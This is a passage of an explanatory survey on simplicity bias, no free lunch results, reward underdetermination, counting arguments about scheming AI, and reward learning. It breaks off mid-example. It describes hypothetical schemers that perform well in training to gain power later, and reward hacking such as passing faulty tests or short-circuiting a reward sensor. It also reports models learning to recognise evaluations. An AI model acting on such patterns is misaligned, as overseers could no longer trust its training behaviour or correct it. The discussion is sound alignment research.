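The bias toward simple functions has to be strong because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks with the strongest bias, the chance that random weights produce any particular function falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so random weights are about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. In the most weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average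 function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, although these were too large for the full analysis.

Larger models are also biased toward simplicity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complex, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller ones did. Training on human text could explain this, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. These also produced simple sequences of 0s and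 1s more often than chance would, and trained versions did so even more.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a bias built for one kind of data helps with another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on the result. The pixels had no meaningful spatial arrangement, but the network still generalised well. They conclude that real data sets share a lot of structure, and that the theorem should play no part in arguments about how to build models.

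Simplicity also gives a guarantee for models with far more adjustable numbers than training examples. For errors counted as 0 or 1, the version in Wilson is

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training examples and K is the complexity of the trained network, for which the size of a compressed file can stand in. What counts is how far the trained network can be compressed, and not how many other functions it could have represented. Wilson cites a network with millions of adjustable numbers whose error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent probability. Random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

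### Guarantees when the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out what remains when the mix of inputs changes. For a learner that chooses from a given set of rules,

error on the new mix ≤ error on the old mix + D + λ.

D is the largest change in how often any two of the rules disagree when the old mix is replaced by the new one. λ is the sum of the best joint rule's errors on the two mixes, where the best joint rule is the one that makes this sum smallest. The proof uses the fact that the learner's rule can be wrong on the new mix only where the best joint rule is wrong or the two rules disagree. They disagree at most D more often on the new mix than on the old one, and on the old mix they can disagree only where at least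 one of them is wrong.

D grows under distribution shift. More training data from the old distribution can lower the first term but not D. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, "always 0" and "first digit" agree on all of the first eight strings and disagree on all of the last eight, so D = 1. "First digit" makes no errors on any of the strings, so λ = 0. The bound then allows an error rate of 100 percent, and a learner that picks "always 0" reaches it. A learner that picks "first digit" makes no errors, even though its bound is also 100 percent. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so which one a learner picks depends on its inductive bias.

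A bias towards simplicity can lead a program to learn the wrong rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues discuss a program that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the program can do well by looking at the background, but it then mistakes a duck in a field for a land bird.

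In their theory, a learner picks the rule with the smallest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the extra bits needed to correct its predictions on the training labels. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per photograph, while a rule about beaks and feet takes 600 bits and needs 0.02. The background rule has the smaller total up to 6,250 photographs, and the rule about beaks and feet has the smaller total after that. More data doesn't always help, because with enough photographs the learner can switch to a still more complex rule that may fail in a new place. For example, the rule might work out where each picture was taken and use the local pattern.

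Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where networks had to judge whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and a set of watermarks was a complex one. As the data grew, the networks switched between clues in the order that the theory predicted. Simplicity bias led them to the colour shortcut when data were scarce, but it also kept them from relying on the watermarks until they had more data.

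Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about preferring simplicity too strongly. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a very simple solution to it is probably a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. That work found that transformers have such an extreme bias toward simplicity that one can construct noisy data sets from which they fail to learn.

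### Simple rules and intended rewards

In the experiments above, every test input already had a correct answer, and the bias helped when those answers followed a simple pattern. But the correct way to extend a reward to new inputs is the one its designers intend, which may be complicated.

Suppose a coding assistant earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests supplied with a task. The rules "pass the tests" and "write code that does what the customer needs" could lead to the same code on every training task. The first rule takes little information to specify, but the second may take a great deal because it depends on what customers are trying to do. A learner with a strong simplicity bias might therefore settle on the first. That rule would predict the training rewards perfectly and have a good guarantee for new tasks of the same kind. The two rules would lead to different results when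 a task has poor tests or none.

A bias toward simplicity sometimes favours the rule the designers intended. "Answer truthfully", for example, is probably simpler than "answer truthfully except about medicine". But the success of neural networks at prediction doesn't show whether the intended rule is usually the simpler one. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the networks with the strongest bias usually settled on a function simpler than the true target. If the intended reward is the more complex of two rules that fit the training scores, the same tendency would favour the other rule, and more scores on inputs where the rules agree would not correct the choice.

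## Why reward on training inputs leaves other behaviour open

The coding assistant can earn the same training reward whether it follows the rule "pass the tests" or the rule "write code that does what the customer needs". This is called underdetermination, where the data fit several answers that disagree on new inputs. A short proof shows that this happens with almost any reward and any training set.

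### The argument

The argument has two premises.

- Training reward depends only on what a policy does on training inputs.
- The available policies are so varied that any behaviour on training inputs can go together with any behaviour on new inputs.

It follows that, for every possible pattern of behaviour on new inputs, some policy combines that pattern with the highest possible training reward.

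To prove this, let π* be a policy with the highest training reward, and let g be any rule for responding to new inputs, however harmful. Let π be the policy that copies π* on training inputs and follows g on all others. The available policies are varied enough to include π. Since π and π* respond identically to every training input, J(π) = J(π*). So π also has the highest training reward, and it follows g on every new input.

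The proof holds even if every training score is correct and the training set is large. Suppose an assistant tidies a customer's files and must either archive or delete each one. It sees 20 yes/no features of a file, such as whether anyone has opened it this year, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 kinds of file. The developers score a million of these, about 95 percent, and each has one right action. A policy with the highest reward must get all million right. It can archive or delete each of the other 48,576 kinds without changing its training reward, so 2^48,576 policies, a number with 14,623 digits, earn the highest reward.

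One of the tied policies archives every unscored file, and another deletes them all. If the developers want a particular action for each unscored kind of file, only one of the tied policies takes the right action on all of them, and fewer than one in 100,000 does so on even 51 percent. Scoring one more kind halves the number of tied policies, so the developers would have to score every kind to leave a single policy. With 40 features instead of 20, scoring a million kinds would cover less than a millionth of them.

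### How far the premises hold

The premise that training reward depends only on behaviour on training inputs is nearly true by definition, because any input that developers score counts as a training input. If a company tests a finished model on extra tasks and retrains it when the results are bad, those tasks become training inputs too, and the argument applies to the remaining inputs. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point doesn't change this, since developers compute it from the model's responses to training prompts. A penalty on large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) is an exception. Two networks can respond identically to every training input and still have weights of different sizes, so this penalty can favour one over the other. But the network with the smaller weights isn't necessarily the one that treats customers' files as intended.

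The premise about varied policies fails for very simple systems. Suppose a thermostat has one adjustable number, a threshold t in whole degrees, and turns the heater on whenever the reading is below t. If it earns full reward only by heating at 69 degrees and not heating at 70, then t must be 70, so two scored inputs fix its behaviour at every temperature. But if the sensor breaks and reports −40 degrees, the thermostat will keep heating a warm room. Its designers would want it to shut down, but no value of t makes it do that and still heat at 69 degrees. Restricting the set of policies in this way removes the ambiguity, but it helps only if the restriction suits the task.

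A neural network is far more flexible than the thermostat, but its behaviour is still constrained. It uses the same weights for every input, so a change that alters its response to one prompt usually alters others. It also can't produce every pattern of behaviour, because there are far more patterns than settings of its weights. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 ten-word prompts, and so about 2^(10^47) ways to answer yes or no to all of them. Strictly speaking, then, the premise is false for language models.

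There is cause for concern if even one policy fits the training scores and does harm on inputs that matter, and networks have more than enough capacity to represent such a policy. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for making mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53 percent on test data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 percent on the same test. Shared weights make some generalisations more likely than others, but they didn't rule out the bad ones in this experiment.

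When a system acts over many steps, its own actions determine which situations it meets, so some situations can go unscored even within the training environment. Suppose a robot earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and it has learned to turn right at the entrance. Its average reward doesn't depend on what it would do in the left-hand corridor, because this policy never goes there. The robot may have explored that corridor early in training, and that experience may still affect how it would act there. Its behaviour in the corridor only starts to matter if the maze changes, for example if someone blocks the path on the right.

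### The reward gap and the policy gap

Training scores don't determine what the reward should be on new inputs or what the trained policy will do on them. We can call the first the reward gap and the second the policy gap.

An example from the discussion of Wentworth (2020), *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, shows that bad behaviour on new inputs can come from either the reward function or the policy. An agent trains on maps that contain no lava. Suppose its reward function gives +100 for stepping on lava, although the designers would have wanted a heavy penalty. The mistake doesn't affect any training score. If the agent later walks into lava, it earns the highest reward available, and the fault lies in how the reward function extends to lava. If the reward function instead correctly gives −100, the agent may still walk into lava because it never met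 any in training. The fault then lies in how the policy extends to lava.

Writing the reward as a program closes the reward gap, in the sense that the program returns a definite number wherever it can run, though that number may differ from the one the designers would want. It doesn't close the policy gap. The developers of the file assistant could write a program that contains the right action for all 1,048,576 kinds of file. If they run it on only a million of them during training, 2^48,576 policies still tie on training reward. The program could score the other 48,576 kinds, but training never used those scores, and the finished policy doesn't run the program when a customer's file arrives.

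Some systems also use a reward function after training. They generate several responses, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. The reward function then affects their behaviour on new inputs, but they can choose only among the responses the policy produced. If the reward function is a learned reward model, their behaviour on new inputs depends on how both the reward model and the policy generalise.

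Wentworth argues that the training setup is at fault whenever *any* policy would do well in training and badly in use, even if training produces a different one. By the proof above, a varied set of policies contains such a policy unless developers score every input that matters. Richard Ngo objected in the discussion that practically every failure on new inputs would then count as a failure of the training setup. Wentworth agreed that the requirement could be split in two. The reward function should give good policies a high reward in actual use, and policies that do well in training should also do well in use. These correspond to the reward gap and the policy gap.

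### What the no free lunch theorem adds

If even two policies earn the same reward in training but behave differently on other inputs, then training reward doesn't determine behaviour on those inputs. This argument doesn't rely on the no free lunch theorem or on any average over problems, so people who reject the theorem's equal weighting of problems, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald do, still have to accept it.

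Under the no free lunch theorem, every tied policy handles half of the unscored kinds of file correctly, averaged over all 2^48,576 possible sets of right answers for those kinds. Any reason to prefer one tied policy therefore has to come from something other than the training scores.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the theorem as a formal version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims differ on emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a policy that behaves well until training ends and badly afterwards gets the same training scores as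 one that always behaves well.

Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish this problem from cases where no amount of data could separate the alternatives. Both can arise with rewards. In the file example, each extra score removes half of the tied policies. But if two policies differ only when there is a clear sign that nobody is scoring them, more scores can't tell them apart, because by definition no scored input contains that sign.

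### From possible to probable

The proof shows that harmful policies exist among those with the highest training reward, but not how likely training is to produce one. A counting argument is an attempt to estimate that probability by comparing the number of harmful and harmless policies.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, develops a counting argument about "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode, meaning one complete run of a task. Carlsmith considers four kinds of model that could earn a high reward:

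- a model whose goal is to collect gold coins;
- a model whose goal is something else that goes closely with collecting coins;
- a model whose goal is the reward itself;
- a schemer, which has some goal beyond the episode and collects coins because doing well in training will help it pursue that goal later.

Each of the three kinds of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves the same way in training whatever its goal is. So more possible schemers than non-schemers get a high reward, and other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

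Counting arguments often go wrong by ignoring selection. For example, factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The argument about schemers partly accounts for this, because it counts only models that would earn a high reward. More training tasks wouldn't obviously help, since a capable schemer would do well on those too. In a later summary, Carlsmith describes the basic worry that almost all the models training might select would be schemers, almost regardless of the reward signal.

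Even if most possible models are schemers, Carlsmith hesitates to conclude that training will probably produce one. That would follow only if each possible model were about equally likely. Similarly, knowing that a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells us little about where Bob ate if we don't know which food he prefers. Carlsmith also imagines that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and that each small adjustment to the weights can rule out at least half of the remaining goals. Then 100 adjustments are enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may make more than a million. The ratio is invented, but the example shows that a modest bias in training can outweigh even an enormous majority of schemer goals.

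Carlsmith gives more weight to the "hazy counting argument". According to this argument, many different goals could lead to scheming and nobody knows which kinds of models training favours, so scheming deserves serious weight unless there is a specific reason to expect non-schemers. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent. That estimate assumes a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, aware of its own situation, and trained with the usual methods of the time on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks.

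### The same counting applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts, contrary to experimental results, that trained networks will overfit, meaning that they will fit the training examples without learning the pattern behind them. A network that generalises has to compute fairly specific outputs on unseen data, while one that overfits can do almost anything there. More possible networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning, other things equal, we should expect training to select one that overfits.

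One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. With 992 pairs in the training set, 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all the training data. The share of these functions that get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate, yet trained networks do generalise to the test problems. Wider networks can represent more functions, nearly all of which generalise badly, so we would expect from counting alone that wider networks generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

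Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Treating a die's six faces as equally likely gives the right odds, but treating every orientation in space as equally likely implies that the die should often come to rest on an edge or a corner, which it practically never does. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason. There also seemed to be "lots of ways" to overfit, and many researchers once expected large networks to do so.

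They also deny that an AI system has a goal in the sense the counting argument requires, where the system has a slot that could hold any of a vast number of goals. On their view, saying that a system has a goal only summarises patterns in its behaviour, so training succeeds if the system behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

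Belrose and Pope's parody is a strong objection to counting every function equally. Their view of goals does less to remove the underlying problem, because even if a goal is only a pattern of behaviour, training scores cover that behaviour only on training inputs. They themselves call it a major open question which patterns will gain or lose influence in situations unlike the training data.

### What to count

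One answer to the parody is that it should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions, because training adjusts the weights and many settings can compute the same function. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay.

Suppose every computer program has exactly 1,000 bits, and the computer ignores any bits after the program ends. A rule that takes 100 bits leaves the other 900 free, so 2^900 programs implement it. A program that memorises its training data might need 600 bits for the data, leaving 400 to determine what it does on other inputs, so there are at most 2^400 such programs. Memorising programs can compute many different functions and the rule is only one, but at least 2^500 times as many programs implement the rule.

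Even when we estimate probabilities by counting programs, strange behaviour on new inputs can still have a substantial probability. Some programs follow the 100-bit rule on training inputs and use the leftover bits to determine their behaviour on all other inputs. These programs must be able to recognise training inputs. If that takes 20 bits, 880 bits are left over, so there is about one such program for every million that follow the rule everywhere. If it takes only 5 bits, perhaps because every new input carries a later date, there is one for every 32. By this count, a change in behaviour is more probable when new inputs are easier to tell apart from training inputs.

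Evidence suggests that something similar holds for real networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how much of the space of possible weights behaves almost exactly like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance that randomly chosen starting weights would do so at 1 in 10^360,000,000. Networks that overfit occupied smaller regions than comparable networks that generalised. This fits the "volume hypothesis", which holds that training generalises well mainly because simple functions take up more of the space of weights.

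The volume of weights doesn't explain everything. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared ordinary training with choosing at random among all the weights that fit the training data. They used small networks, two image datasets, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Ordinary training did better on unseen images, though its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. So with little data, the training method has an important bias of its own. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. It is still unknown whether the same is true of all short programs, and what this means for practical training methods.

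These results help explain why networks learn addition, but they don't settle the argument about schemers. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity describe the same thing in two ways. A program that specifies "the goal is helpfulness" uses some of its bits on that goal. A program that takes its goal from whatever is in memory leaves those bits free, so there are more programs of that kind. Byrnes also pointed out that a schemer's skills do generalise, since it gives the right answers in training by working out what will serve its goal. The success of addition networks is therefore weak evidence against schemers. But Byrnes accepted that counting would provide negligible evidence of danger if there were other reasons to think that models that understand their own situation are unlikely to scheme.

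Critics replied in the same discussion that the number of candidate goals doesn't matter once we weight them by simplicity. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the probability of heads is close to 0.6. In the same way, we can conclude little from the large number of wrong goals until we know how much weight each one has.

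*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty of choosing weights. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The answers differ because each method treats something different as equally likely, and calling a chord or a goal "random" doesn't specify what that should be.

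One commenter objected that almost any weighting of possible goals would give friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone deliberately built in a preference for them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Perhaps only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, the author replied, yet natural selection produces legs quite reliably. We don't know whether AI training selects for safety in a similar way. The author concludes that counting should provide some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

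A high probability of *some* unintended goal would also not show that catastrophe is likely. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent on new inputs but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some goal misgeneralisation may occur and escape detection. But no known example comes close to what arguments for catastrophe require, and many involve very simple systems. One learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. This makes simple confusion less likely in capable models, although a system that can explain what its designers wanted may still pursue something else.

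### Weighing motivations by more than their number

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) combine counting with other considerations. They use "motivation" for a pattern inside the model that favours actions expected to lead to a particular outcome. They intend the term to help predict behaviour, and don't assume that the model contains a separate part for its goals.

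The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding agent, the diagram runs from its actions to the tests it passes and its score from a reward model, then to its total reward, the motivation's influence after training, and the long-term results of that influence. For each possible motivation, one then asks whether acting on it would lead training to strengthen it. An agent that tries to pass only the correct tests does fairly well, but it could earn more reward by also passing faulty tests and writing whatever the reward model scores highly. The motivation the developers intended is therefore at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed.

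Three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible in the basic model. A "fitness-seeker" pursues reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. A schemer pursues influence because it would later help with some other goal. A "kludge" combines narrower motivations, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reader in conversations, which together earn the highest reward. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) stresses that all three lead to the same behaviour in training but can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. The diagram therefore excludes many motivations but leaves all three of these possible, as the proof of underdetermination would suggest.

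Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add what they call implicit priors, which are reasons other than reward to expect one motivation over another. Several of these priors conflict with each other.

| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Many different long-term goals lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| One general motivation may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges |
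| Acting directly on a habit takes less reasoning | Kludges over the other two |
| Pursuing reward directly skips the reasoning about a distant goal | Fitness-seekers over schemers |
| A long-term goal that never affects behaviour in training may fade | Reward-seekers over schemers |
| Human text and written instructions may make the intended motivation prominent | The intended motivation |

Mallen and Shlegeris don't turn these into probabilities. They also don't expect training to find the behaviour with the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without using some tricks that would have earned more reward, because those tricks never came up during training. So an intended motivation could still win out even if it earns slightly less reward.

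The order of events in training may matter too. If training penalizes an AI system early on for a crude form of cheating, the system may never discover a subtler form that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris say their model won't be very useful if such accidents largely determine the outcome. Mallen later added that the model leaves out the effect of an AI system's own reflection on its motivations, which might be the main influence.

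To tell the candidates apart, developers need inputs on which they would behave differently. One proposal is to credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something plainly harmful or useless. A model that pursues reward should accept, even if it expects developers to train the tendency away afterwards. A model that pursues lasting influence should refuse, and so should one with the motivation its developers intended, so the test can reveal a reward-seeker but can't distinguish between the other two. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes such tests, they may also teach it to recognise tests, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

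## No free lunch results for learned rewards

Developers can tell whether a model behaves well on new inputs only if someone knows which behaviour deserves a reward there. They often have to learn this from data, such as observed rewards, people's actions or people's comparisons. Several theorems describe how far such data determine the reward. Many of them measure regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Some are called "no free lunch" theorems, but only the result on corrupted rewards leads to equal averages like those in the original theorem.

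### Rewards that may be corrupted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. Its introductory example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which makes the sensor show the highest possible reward. Each state, or situation the robot can be in, has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns this true reward into the observed one, and the function can vary by state. The robot sees only the observed rewards.

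"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

Suppose the robot has 100 time steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes. Its sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If the sensor is right, showers are worth 1 and cakes 0. If it is wrong in both places, showers could be worth 0 and cakes 1. A robot that spends x steps in the shower has a regret of 100 − x if the sensor is right and x if it is wrong. Always showering or always baking therefore risks a regret of 100. Splitting the time evenly limits the regret to 50, and no policy has a better worst case, because the two regrets always add up to 100.

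The general proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy's observations are the same in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, t. Let M and m be the total true rewards that the best and worst policies get in the original world. The best policy in the mirror world then gets t − m. A policy that gets G in the original world has a regret of M − G there and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

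The sum M − m doesn't depend on the policy, so if every combination of true reward and corruption has equal weight, all policies have the same average regret, just as all learners have the same average error in the original theorem. Unlike in that theorem, the robot's ignorance isn't limited to new inputs, because it may already have visited every state.

Everitt and colleagues don't consider the theorem surprising, because if rewards can be corrupted in any way, observed rewards carry no information about true ones. They then studied much easier problems, in which only a few states can be corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward stays in the state that shows 1. If that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state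 that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1, the agent loses 0.9 at every step. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence has the same worst case, because for almost any prior it will still prefer one state after visiting them all, and that state may be corrupt.

The robot can't reliably learn the shower's reward because it can observe that reward only while in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the robot can also get information about a state from outside it, for example from a supervisor's evaluation or from stories that describe it. Suppose two rooms are each worth 0 or 1, and readings are faulty in at most one room. If the robot can judge only the room it is in, and reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, the true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it can judge both rooms from each of them,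 and reads "0 and 1" both times, the true values must be 0 and 1, because otherwise the readings in both rooms would be faulty.

Let q be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, because most of the readings are then correct. If this holds for every state, an agent that treats rewards as evidence has an average regret per step that falls to zero over time. The condition is plausible for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is, but not for a supervisor who is mistaken about showers, since the robot would hear the same mistake in every room.

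### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner receives no rewards and has to infer them from what a person does. People don't always act in their own interest, so the learner also has to work out how the person's preferences lead to actions. Mindermann and Armstrong represent this link as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and ask which combinations of planner and reward function would produce that behaviour.

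Every possible reward function is compatible with a person's actual policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

Less artificial planners cause trouble too. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice | What a helpful assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea | Tea |
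| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Tea | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits | Tea | Either |

Watching the person in more cafés wouldn't help, because someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R do the same thing everywhere.

A preference for simplicity doesn't solve this problem, though it makes learning possible in many other settings. Adding a few symbols turns a program that describes a maximiser of R into one that describes a minimiser of −R, and an equally small change turns it back. The shortest programs for the two therefore differ in length by at most a small constant, and the intended one may not be shorter.

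The description with fixed habits and no preferences is also about as simple as any that fits the person's behaviour. Any program that specifies a fitting planner and reward can produce the person's policy by running the planner on the reward, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a set of fixed habits. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the description people would find reasonable is much longer, since it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support by pointing to the variation in people's judgements of what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of it. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could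 invent a language in which the intended description is a single symbol.

Mindermann and Armstrong's result isn't a no free lunch theorem in the strict sense, although they call it one. It doesn't average over problems, and no input is new to the learner, which can already predict everything the person will do. They also compare it to Hume's argument that what is the case never implies what ought to be. To infer the person's reward, a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour can't supply. A common one is that people usually choose the better option and make random mistakes. This rules out the tea drinker who seeks the lowest reward, but it also leads the learner to read a systematic mistake, such as repeatedly putting off a medical appointment, as a preference. People infer each other's preferences, often with similar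 results, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share such assumptions.

### Rewards that fit the same data

Even if the learner knows how the data depend on the reward and has unlimited data, several reward functions may still fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ones remain for each kind of data.

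One kind of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives the size of the bonus in each state and γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the bonuses cancel, apart from the one for the starting state, which no policy can affect. Potential shaping therefore never changes which policy is best.

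Another kind of ambiguity arises when an action has several possible outcomes. The rewards for individual outcomes can change while the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution.

| Unlimited data from | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal bonuses in all starting states; rewards for steps that never occur |
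| The policy of a person who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The policy of a person who takes every best action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in value. Perfect comparisons give only the order. If we know only that someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether they would take B over a coin toss between A and C.

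Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy. For most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied, this is true as long as the environment stays the same. When the environment changes, rewards that fit the data can lead to very different best policies.

Suppose a learner watches someone choose between two routes for a delivery robot. The main road always has a reward of 0. An icy shortcut gets the robot there early half of the time, with reward u, and makes it fall the other half, with reward v. The person chooses the two routes equally often, so the learner infers that the shortcut is also worth 0 on average. Then v = −u, but u could be any number. The true values may be 10 for arriving early and −10 for falling, but the same choices also fit −10 for arriving early and 10 for falling.

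In spring, the robot arrives early 90 percent of the time, so the shortcut is worth 0.9u + 0.1v = 0.8u. This is 8 under the true reward and −8 under the other one, so the other reward would keep the robot on the main road. A value of 1,250 for u also fits the winter data and makes the shortcut worth 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed and any average value we choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment.

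More varied data can remove this ambiguity. If the learner also watches the person's choices in spring and infers that the shortcut is worth 8, then u must be 10 and v must be −10. Comparing an early arrival directly with a fall would also work. The ambiguity doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not the outcome. But none of this helps with situations that were impossible in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states reachable in the new environment are very different, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. They don't call this a no free lunch theorem, and the result depends on which rewards fit the data, not on an average over problems.

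### Mistaking means for ends

These results assume that the learner has the right model of how people's choices depend on the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a plausible but wrong model can do badly even with unlimited data.

Their example has three states, which could be an ordinary day, a day of queueing for a ticket, and the day of a concert. An ordinary day is worth 0, queueing −1 and the concert 200. Each ordinary day brings a 1 percent chance to queue. After queueing, a person can go to the concert or queue for another day, and after the concert ordinary days resume. The best policy is to queue once whenever tickets are available and then go to the concert. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 199, or about 1.95 per day. The worst policy is to queue forever, which earns −1 per day.

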